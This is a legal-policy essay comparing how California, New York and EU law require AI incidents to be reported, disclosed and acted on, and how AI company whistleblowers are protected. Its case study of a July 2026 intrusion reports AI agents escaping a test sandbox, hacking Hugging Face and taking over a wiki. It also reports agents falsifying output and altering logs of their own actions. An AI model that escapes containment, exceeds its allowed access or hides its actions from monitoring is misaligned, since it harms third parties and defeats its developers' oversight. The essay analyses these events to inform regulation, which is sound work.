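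Deception is the only item that could warn officials before anyone gets hurt, but it is defined narrowly. A model that deceives only customers or other companies doesn't count, and one that breaks out of a restricted environment without hiding it may not count either. The developer is also the first to judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But the exception for testing covers only evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour, so the developer couldn't use it if a model tampered with its activity logs during an ordinary coding test.

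These limits already matter in practice. In November 2026 the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Yet the state said the July intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Governor's recommendations, which a state agency developed in consultation with Cal OES, include broader incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California will need to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

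The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is much broader. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

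One death is enough to meet this definition, whether or not a human was directing the model. Because the definition depends on harm, it doesn't clearly cover stolen weights that nobody has used yet. The Code of Practice fills that gap for its signatories by requiring them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

### Deadlines and contents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines in days. The table applies the three sets of rules to four invented cases. The European column follows the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Code.

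| What happens | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, for a Code signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have hurt nobody so far | No report | No report | 5 days |
| A criminal directs a model to wreck a city's water system, causing $50 million in damage but no injuries | No report | No report | 2 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and one person dies as a result | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
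| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring but causes no harm | 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | No fixed deadline, unless it is a serious cybersecurity breach |

Europe's Code allows ten days to report a death but only two to report damage to infrastructure. Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices, sets the same deadlines. One possible reason for the difference is that a failed water system can hurt many more people within days, while it may take a week to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

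When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as the number of days allowed. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a company has good reason, from its logs, to believe on 1 March that an incident has occurred, and its investigators confirm it on 20 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April. The Code is closer to New York's approach, because its deadlines start once a signatory reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

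Both states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the rule applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced plans to attack a hospital with them next week, the theft would not yet count as a critical safety incident, because nobody would have been hurt. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but neither law would require it to.

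The reports can be very short. The statutes require the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. They don't mention the cause, the number of people hurt or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. Cal OES could ask for more on its form, since the statute sets only a minimum. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

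The Code calls for much more than California's four items. The first report must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and what the company has done about it. It must also recommend what authorities should do. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the inputs and outputs that contributed to the incident, how the safeguards failed, and any related near misses. An official could use this information to judge whether other companies' models have the same weakness, but would probably have to contact the company to do so with only the items California requires.

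California could also stop receiving some of these reports. Both states can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer may then follow that rule instead. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so if Congress created a federal system, Cal OES might have to ask the federal government about incidents at California companies.

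### Models used inside the company

Summaries of risk from internal use may be the most valuable confidential documents, because a company that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it. A large developer must send the government a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the other schedule and tells Cal OES in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to it.

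The statutes don't say what a summary must contain, and they require one only if the company has done an assessment. How often a company assesses its internal models depends largely on its own framework. A company whose framework requires monthly assessments would give the state more to read than one whose framework requires a review only "as appropriate".

A company does not have to tell the state before it starts using a new model. Suppose a developer sends its quarterly summary on 1 January, then finishes training a much stronger model on 5 January and starts using it for its own research. Cal OES may not hear about the model until the next summary on 1 April, by which time the model could have spent nearly three months helping to build its successor. If the company releases the model to customers on 20 March, the public transparency report will come out before the confidential summary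 does.

### What can come out again

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use reports, and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The exemption has no time limit, so Cal OES can refuse a request for a report that is ten years old. It also doesn't require anyone to weigh the public interest in releasing a particular report.

Since 2004, California's constitution has required any new law that limits access to official records to include findings on what interest it protects and why. For SB 53, the Legislature met this requirement with one sentence about public safety and incident response. The same provision also requires courts to read such limits narrowly, which may be more useful to a journalist. SB 53 exempts the reports but doesn't mention other records about them. A log of how many reports Cal OES has received isn't obviously exempt, and neither are the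 letters in which companies tell Cal OES that they have chosen a schedule longer than three months. Cal OES could still refuse to release these records under the Public Records Act's general exceptions, but it would have to justify the refusal.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. California's law doesn't extend this permission to internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. The Attorney General, who alone can sue a company for failing to send a proper summary, may therefore have no clear way to read one.

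New York handles this better because the bill published by its State Senate lets the office share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

New York also exempts both kinds of document from its freedom of information law, but the exemption seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but section 1422 is the section that requires companies to submit the summaries. A requester could argue that the summaries therefore aren't exempt. I doubt this would work, because companies submit them confidentially under section 1422 and a court could easily see what the legislature meant. Even if it did work, New York's general exceptions for trade secrets and public safety might apply.

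A copy sent to a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, because state exemptions don't bind federal agencies. The agency would probably still refuse to release most of it. Federal law protects confidential commercial information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies haven't had to show that its release would cause them substantial competitive harm.

### What Cal OES has set up so far

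Cal OES has opened an online portal for both kinds of document. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially. Anyone, including a customer or a security researcher, can report a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

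The page doesn't say how many reports have arrived. A large developer that followed the default schedule from 1 January 2026 would have sent three internal-use summaries by December. Six such developers would have sent about eighteen. But companies may have chosen longer schedules, so the public can't tell how many summaries Cal OES has received.

### Two incidents among six companies

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report won't include internal-use summaries. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish the report, but anyone can ask for a copy because it isn't on the list of exempt documents. The Attorney General will produce a similar report on disclosures by employees.

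New York's first report is due from 1 January 2028. It must include anonymised information about incidents, anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that the office recommends. The office could use the report to describe in general terms what it has learned from internal-use summaries. Both states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

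Suppose six companies are covered and two incidents happen in 2027. Cal OES might report that it reviewed two critical safety incidents, that both involved a model deceiving its developer, and that one was associated with internal use. A hospital that relies on one company's model would want to know whether that company was involved. If the incidents were independent and each was equally likely to have happened at any of the six companies, the chance that at least one happened at the hospital's supplier is 1 − (5/6 × 5/6) = 11/36, or about 31 percent. That is enough to worry the hospital, but it doesn't justify switching suppliers because the other five companies each have the same chance.

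The yearly totals won't reveal much of a trend either. A rise from two incidents in 2027 to four in 2028 could be chance, even though the press would report that incidents had doubled. If six incidents fall at random across two equally dangerous years, the second year gets four or more of them about 34 percent of the time. An increase could also mean that companies had become better at noticing deception.

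More detail would help, but it could reveal which company was involved. If the report said that the incident happened in March and involved a model customers used to write software, reporters might identify the developer within an hour. The federal agency that runs Medicare avoids a similar problem by suppressing counts from one to ten in the data it releases. Under that rule, Cal OES could not publish a count of two.

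An incident report from one of six companies may not stay anonymous. A reporter could ask each company whether it had filed one. Companies with nothing to report have good reason to say so, and a false denial might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If four companies said no and two declined to comment, people would suspect those two. The companies could prevent this by all refusing to discuss their filings, but a company with nothing to report would gain little by refusing.

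Cal OES could make the report more useful by describing what went wrong without naming the company. NASA has done this for aviation since the 1970s. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, and it removes identifying details and publishes many of them in a public database. An account of how a model disabled the software monitoring it would help other developers and might not identify the company. The word "aggregated" is an obstacle because it suggests combined figures. New York's report could include such accounts more easily, since the office can add whatever it considers relevant to safety.

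### Asking the Commission for a report

The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish even a yearly count of serious incidents, but Europeans have a stronger right to ask for the reports. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the Commission, including those it received from companies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a journalist in Brussels could ask for every serious-incident report it received under Article 55, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 if it extends the deadline.

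Article 78 of the AI Act limits disclosure but doesn't make everything secret. It requires authorities to respect confidentiality to protect particular interests, including trade secrets, public security, and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. Regulation 1049/2001 has exceptions for similar interests. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. When only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

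The EU's Court of Justice has ruled both for and against withholding companies' documents. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), it let the Commission presume that disclosing documents from a cartel case would do harm, without examining each one. The Commission would probably want a similar presumption for AI files, particularly during an investigation. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a company's clinical study report, because the company had not explained concretely how disclosing particular passages would harm it. An AI incident report resembles the clinical study report in one important way, since both describe the dangers of a product already in use.

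A request would probably fail while the AI Office was still investigating, but one made a year after the company had fixed the problem would have a reasonable chance of obtaining the date, the model's name and a description of the harm. The inputs that defeated the safeguards would probably stay secret, as they should. The applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider a refusal, then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court. This is a real advantage over California on the openness test, because a California court that found a document to be an incident report would have little else to consider.

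### The case for confidentiality

Companies will report more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be published. The US statutes require so little that a company that fears publicity can comply with a two-sentence statement, while one that trusts Cal OES might attach its full investigation. Public disclosure also has drawbacks for companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026).

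The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is weaker for compulsory reports than for voluntary ones. NASA depends on people choosing to report, whereas large developers face penalties if they don't file. Some companies also publish this kind of information without being legally required to. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) describes six reports that OpenAI disclosed about such behaviour in AI models. Evidently not every company stays silent for fear of embarrassment, though companies presumably choose to publish the incidents they can explain.

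Security is a better reason for secrecy. An early incident report might describe a security flaw that the company hasn't fixed, and publishing it would invite others to exploit it. Publicity can also disrupt the response, for example by alerting thieves that the police are watching the server where they keep stolen model weights. A company that must report within 72 hours may also make mistakes, such as blaming the wrong model or overestimating the damage.

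These reasons weaken with time, and once the investigation is over they no longer justify withholding the whole report. Releasing incident reports after, say, a year, with anything still secret removed, would keep most of the benefits of confidentiality. The 1986 right-to-know law for chemicals already makes follow-up notices about accidents public. Under US securities rules, a listed company must generally disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it can delay on security grounds only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. California's exemption is permanent and doesn't require anyone to find a risk in the particular case.

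### Whether anyone must warn the public

None of the three laws requires anyone to warn the public about a dangerous AI incident. The 24-hour rule in the US laws requires only a report to an authority, and the laws don't say what the authority must do next. The AI Act allows, but doesn't oblige, the Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which customers would notice.

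Officials could still choose to issue a warning. Cal OES runs California's State Warning Center, so it has the staff and equipment. SB 53 doesn't forbid it from using what it learns from an incident report, and California courts generally interpret public-records exemptions as allowing agencies to withhold documents, not requiring them to. But SB 53 doesn't list the public among the recipients of these reports, and it requires officials to carefully consider trade secrets before sending a report even to another agency. An official deciding whether to issue an alert might reasonably worry about breaking the law.

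The Aarhus Convention is much clearer. It requires authorities to immediately share information that could help people protect themselves when a threat to health or the environment is imminent. The EU and all its member states are parties. If a serious-incident report showed that someone had used a model to make a pathogen and was about to release it, the rule as worded would oblige the authority holding the report to warn people. The rule's scope is open to argument because the convention is about environmental matters, and it probably wouldn't cover an attack on a bank's computers. The United States isn't a party, so Californians and New Yorkers can't rely on it.

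The Clery Act, a federal law on campus crime, imposes a comparable duty. Universities must notify students and staff immediately once they confirm an emergency that threatens health or safety on campus, unless a notice would compromise efforts to help victims or contain the emergency. A similar exception would address most of the concern about disrupting the response to an AI incident, and it would apply only while that concern lasted.

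If somebody stole a model that was good at hacking, a warning would let a hospital's technical staff install overdue security updates that night, and a water company could disconnect its control systems from the internet. Most people couldn't do much with that warning, but if the danger were a pathogen, they could stay at home. A duty modelled on the Clery Act would make Cal OES warn the people at risk as soon as it confirmed an imminent threat, unless a warning would make the threat harder to contain. The duty would help only if Cal OES knew about the threat, so California would also have to require developers to report dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, starting with stolen weights.

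## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026 several OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and the models searched for the answers to the test. No human told them to attack another company. Nobody was hurt, and California later said that SB 53 hadn't required OpenAI to report the incident.

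Many copies of the models, called agents, took part. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied their behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

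Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security staff to the agents, and the staff linked them to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, calling the incident "unprecedented" and its findings preliminary. In a fuller account on 26 August, OpenAI added that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than a month before the attack.

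Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*), and Meta also disclosed an incident. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from other developers didn't prove their models had caused no incidents. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

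### The four US definitions

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four definitions of a critical safety incident. The table compares each definition with the July intrusion.

| Definition | What happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, alteration or unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Death or injury |
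| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Models carried out a cyberattack without human direction | Any sign that over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, was likely |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Models left their test environment and acted against their developer's wishes | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some records of their own actions | Possibly the increased risk, and possibly the deception |

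Only the deception definition needs much argument. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through the definition's elements in July and concluded that the incident arguably didn't qualify. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August investigation partly answered that question. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained deliberately falsified output, and that some agents altered logs of their actions. The deception was mostly aimed at the software that scored the test and only rarely seemed aimed at people. OpenAI would have a weak case that tricking this software isn't deceiving the developer, because the program scores agents on OpenAI's behalf. It could better argue that a scoring program measures ability and is neither a control nor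 a form of monitoring, but the altered logs are harder to explain away.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so deception during it could still be reportable, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining element, increased risk, the hardest to satisfy. They pointed out that the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which is far from a catastrophe. OpenAI, however, called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. But under the statute, the model must have deceived its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsified output that the investigators found was easy to spot.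 The alarming part was how well the agents hacked and cooperated, and a model can do both without deceiving its developer.

California officials were therefore probably right that the law's text did not require the hack to be reported, though the question is closer than they suggested. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho's report for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company.

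Snow gave this answer sixteen days before the investigators published their findings on the falsified records. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI's 15-day deadline would have passed even earlier, on 3 or 4 August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to establish deception and increased risk before they have to report, though reports are meant to help officials discover such things. A simpler trigger, such as a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, would avoid this problem because the developer could usually confirm it within hours.

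All four definitions also require a frontier model. Arnold and Llerena treat both OpenAI models as frontier models, but Sam McCandlish thinks the computing threshold left the incident outside the rules, and the public can't tell who is right.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned less from it than from OpenAI's voluntary posts, because the law would have required the company only to send Cal OES a brief, confidential report.

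### New York's law, before and after the amendment

The answer would probably have been the same if the RAISE Act had been in force in July 2026, because New York's four definitions are identical to California's. According to Arnold and Llerena, the definitions in Illinois's SB 315 are also identical.

New York's shorter deadline would have applied only if the incident had qualified and the model had a connection with New York. OpenAI would then have had until about 23 July to report it. GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly have that connection because it has customers in New York. An internal research model at a San Francisco company might not, unless it was running on computers in New York.

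The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) sets out its definition of a "safety incident". Apart from actual critical harm, a developer had to report any of four events if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
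- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape of a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

The Hugging Face intrusion fits two of these well. OpenAI's researchers asked the agents to solve hacking exercises, but nobody asked them to enter another company's systems. The test environment was also a technical control, and it failed badly.

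The original Act would probably have covered the intrusion. The remaining requirement was that the intrusion be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which the Act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One way a model could cause such harm was by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Breaking into a company's computers is close to the behaviour the legislature had in mind. A developer could still argue, as OpenAI might under SB 53, that stealing test answers is far from a billion-dollar disaster, but the Act didn't require the evidence to come from deception or the increase in risk to be material.

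The original Act would also have been in force by July 2026. It was due to take effect 90 days after Governor Hochul signed it, which she did on 19 December 2025, so without the amendment it would have applied from 19 March 2026. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

Since OpenAI told the public within two days, a report in July would have added little. A report in late May about the unauthorised internet access could have been far more useful, because officials would have known about the problem some six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They might have asked OpenAI to stop its tests, or at least asked what else the agents had been doing. But I doubt OpenAI would have reported it. OpenAI says that the people responsible for responding in early July didn't grasp what the earlier behaviour meant,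 and a company won't report a critical failure it doesn't recognise, however broad the definition.

### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the AI Office about their incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion within about two days of the company's first alert.

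Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The difference could depend on whether a released model is involved. Article 55's reporting duty begins once a provider has placed a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, and OpenAI says that Sol agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the duty never applied.

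It would be strange for the duty to depend on the model responsible for about a twentieth of the activity. OpenAI might even contest that link by arguing that the version of Sol it tested, which had weaker safeguards than customers get, was a different model. This argument would be weak if OpenAI had only switched off separate filters, but stronger if it had retrained the model to refuse fewer requests.

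The dispute about unreleased models concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. Küsters also points out that the most demanding tests of a model's capabilities happen before release, so the exemption applies while a developer is finding out what the model can do.

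The European Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a provider's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This works well for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider can't ignore risks that arose during development, but less well for a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The agents acted in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI could argue that it never meant to run such a test.

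If that argument succeeded, the Act would apply to a company that deliberately and carefully tested a model outside the laboratory, but not to one that accidentally let a model escape. A court could avoid this result by holding that Article 2(8) exempts the test but not what the models did to other people's systems afterwards. That seems the most sensible reading, although that distinction isn't in the article's text. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, partly because the Act is product legislation built around when a product goes on the market.

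Even if the Act covered the test, the intrusion might not be a serious incident. It killed nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. To classify it as serious, the AI Office would have to find serious harm to property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the facts better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report.

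A cautious company has good reason to report when the law is unclear, since the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But OpenAI's reporting record is mixed. Its agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so The Next Web found no obvious deadline for reporting it. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report on a separate incident in May involving the software site RubyGems.

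Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the activity on the wiki. Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure to settle how companies should report incidents that happen before release. Guidance would be the quickest, but it couldn't override a court's broad reading of the exemption.

### Calls to widen SB 53

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still called the law strong in late July but was more critical by September. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion if the governor had signed it, and that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, with financial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. He is probably right that SB 1047's reporting duty would have covered the intrusion, since the bill defined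 safety incidents much as New York's original Act did. Governor Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed such an update, which would extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and "compromise the third party's ...". OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

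The proposed wording has one clear advantage over SB 53's definitions, because it covers conduct that *could* cause harm. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without anyone having to prove deception or a risk of mass death. But it fits that incident so closely that it would miss others:

- A model that escapes into its own developer's network wouldn't count, because no third party is involved.
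- The takeover of the German wiki probably wouldn't count either, unless the agents could have reached confidential information.
- A model that breaks into a hospital's computers and deletes files without exposing them would bypass security controls, but might not compromise anything confidential.

A definition that required only one of OpenAI's two conditions would cover the hospital case. It would cover the warning signs of late May only if it also included models that get around their own developer's controls.

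Critics suspect that OpenAI's request serves its own interests. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the chief executive Darren Kimura points out that competitors may be less able to afford the new safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards have required a lot of engineering and delayed its research. It has already decided to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models during many kinds of training and testing, so a law requiring this would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that hadn't started.

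The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't a good reason to reject the proposal, because California could limit the new duty to large frontier developers, as it does with most of SB 53, which would exempt start-ups with little revenue. Self-interest may explain the narrow definition better than it explains the request. A company that has just suffered one kind of incident has an obvious reason to support a rule about that kind, especially if the alternative would cover everything its models do in testing.

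The proposal also does little for the public's right to know. As Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, OpenAI asked for monitoring and better security, but not for the monitoring's findings to be made public. People inside OpenAI had already noticed the agents' behaviour in late May. More monitoring might have made the company act sooner, but Hugging Face would still have depended on OpenAI to warn it.

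## Protection for employees who speak

OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53 didn't require the company to report this, so outsiders could have learned of it only if one of those employees had spoken up. The same is true of a failed test that a company leaves out of a summary, or a dangerous model that it never releases. Whether the public hears about these risks depends partly on what can happen to employees who speak up.

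### The 2024 exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement or risk losing their shares in the company. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned that February, told a US Senate hearing in September that people who refused to sign lost all their equity. He said those who signed had to "effectively not criticize the company" and keep the agreement secret. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it.

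A ban on criticism does more damage than a ban on leaking secrets because it stops a former employee from calling a published safety report misleading, even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential.

In June 2024, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. They asked companies for four commitments:

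- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

California's law goes some way towards the first two. It does nothing about the last.

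### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody knows yet how many people that includes. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, a court could limit the definition to a company's safety team or extend it to anyone who works on information security.

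The whistleblower chapter's definition of an incident supports the broader reading. Under the rules for reporting incidents to the state, stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. In the whistleblower chapter, a theft that damages property also counts, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. An engineer who protects the company's servers from industrial spies is therefore managing the risk of a critical safety incident, even if nobody expects a theft to hurt anyone.

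However, this broader definition affects only who counts as a covered employee, and not every theft is a protected subject. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to steal $20 million from the company's customers, and the company tells nobody. The company hasn't violated SB 53's reporting duty, because the theft injured no one. To be protected for disclosing the theft, a security engineer at the company would need reasonable cause to believe that the thieves could now kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

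Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause that much harm. This overstates the burden, since an employee with reasonable cause is protected even if they turn out to be wrong. But LawAI also worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. That concern is reasonable, because a researcher who finds a serious flaw may not know whether it could kill thirty people or three hundred, and SB 53 treats only the larger number as a catastrophe.

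The text of SB 53 doesn't support the Public Press's report that the law fails to protect employees who speak before any harm occurs. A danger resulting from a foreseeable risk exists before the harm does, and a company can violate SB 53 by publishing a misleading report without hurting anyone.

### Where a covered employee may take a concern

SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it may not include members of Congress.

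The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, outside researchers, the general public or the people in danger. If an OpenAI employee had realised in early July 2026 that agents were about to break into Hugging Face, SB 53 might have protected a call to the Attorney General, but it wouldn't have protected a call to Hugging Face, which could have done more about the break-in that night.

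SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the permitted recipients. A company therefore can't enforce an exit agreement against a researcher who reports a danger to the Attorney General. But the law doesn't forbid a company from making a departing researcher promise never to criticise it in a newspaper, which was the part of OpenAI's agreement that mattered most to the public.

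Large frontier developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This makes it harder for a manager to keep a complaint from the board.

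Anonymity may not last long in practice. If five people ran a test and one of them complains about it, the company can probably guess who it was, and LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

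### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a danger, so the outcome of a case depends a lot on who has to prove what. Suppose a covered employee reports a danger to the Attorney General on 1 June and is laid off with others on 1 July. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have laid her off anyway for legitimate reasons. A layoff list drawn up in early May, before her report, with her name on it would help the company a great deal.

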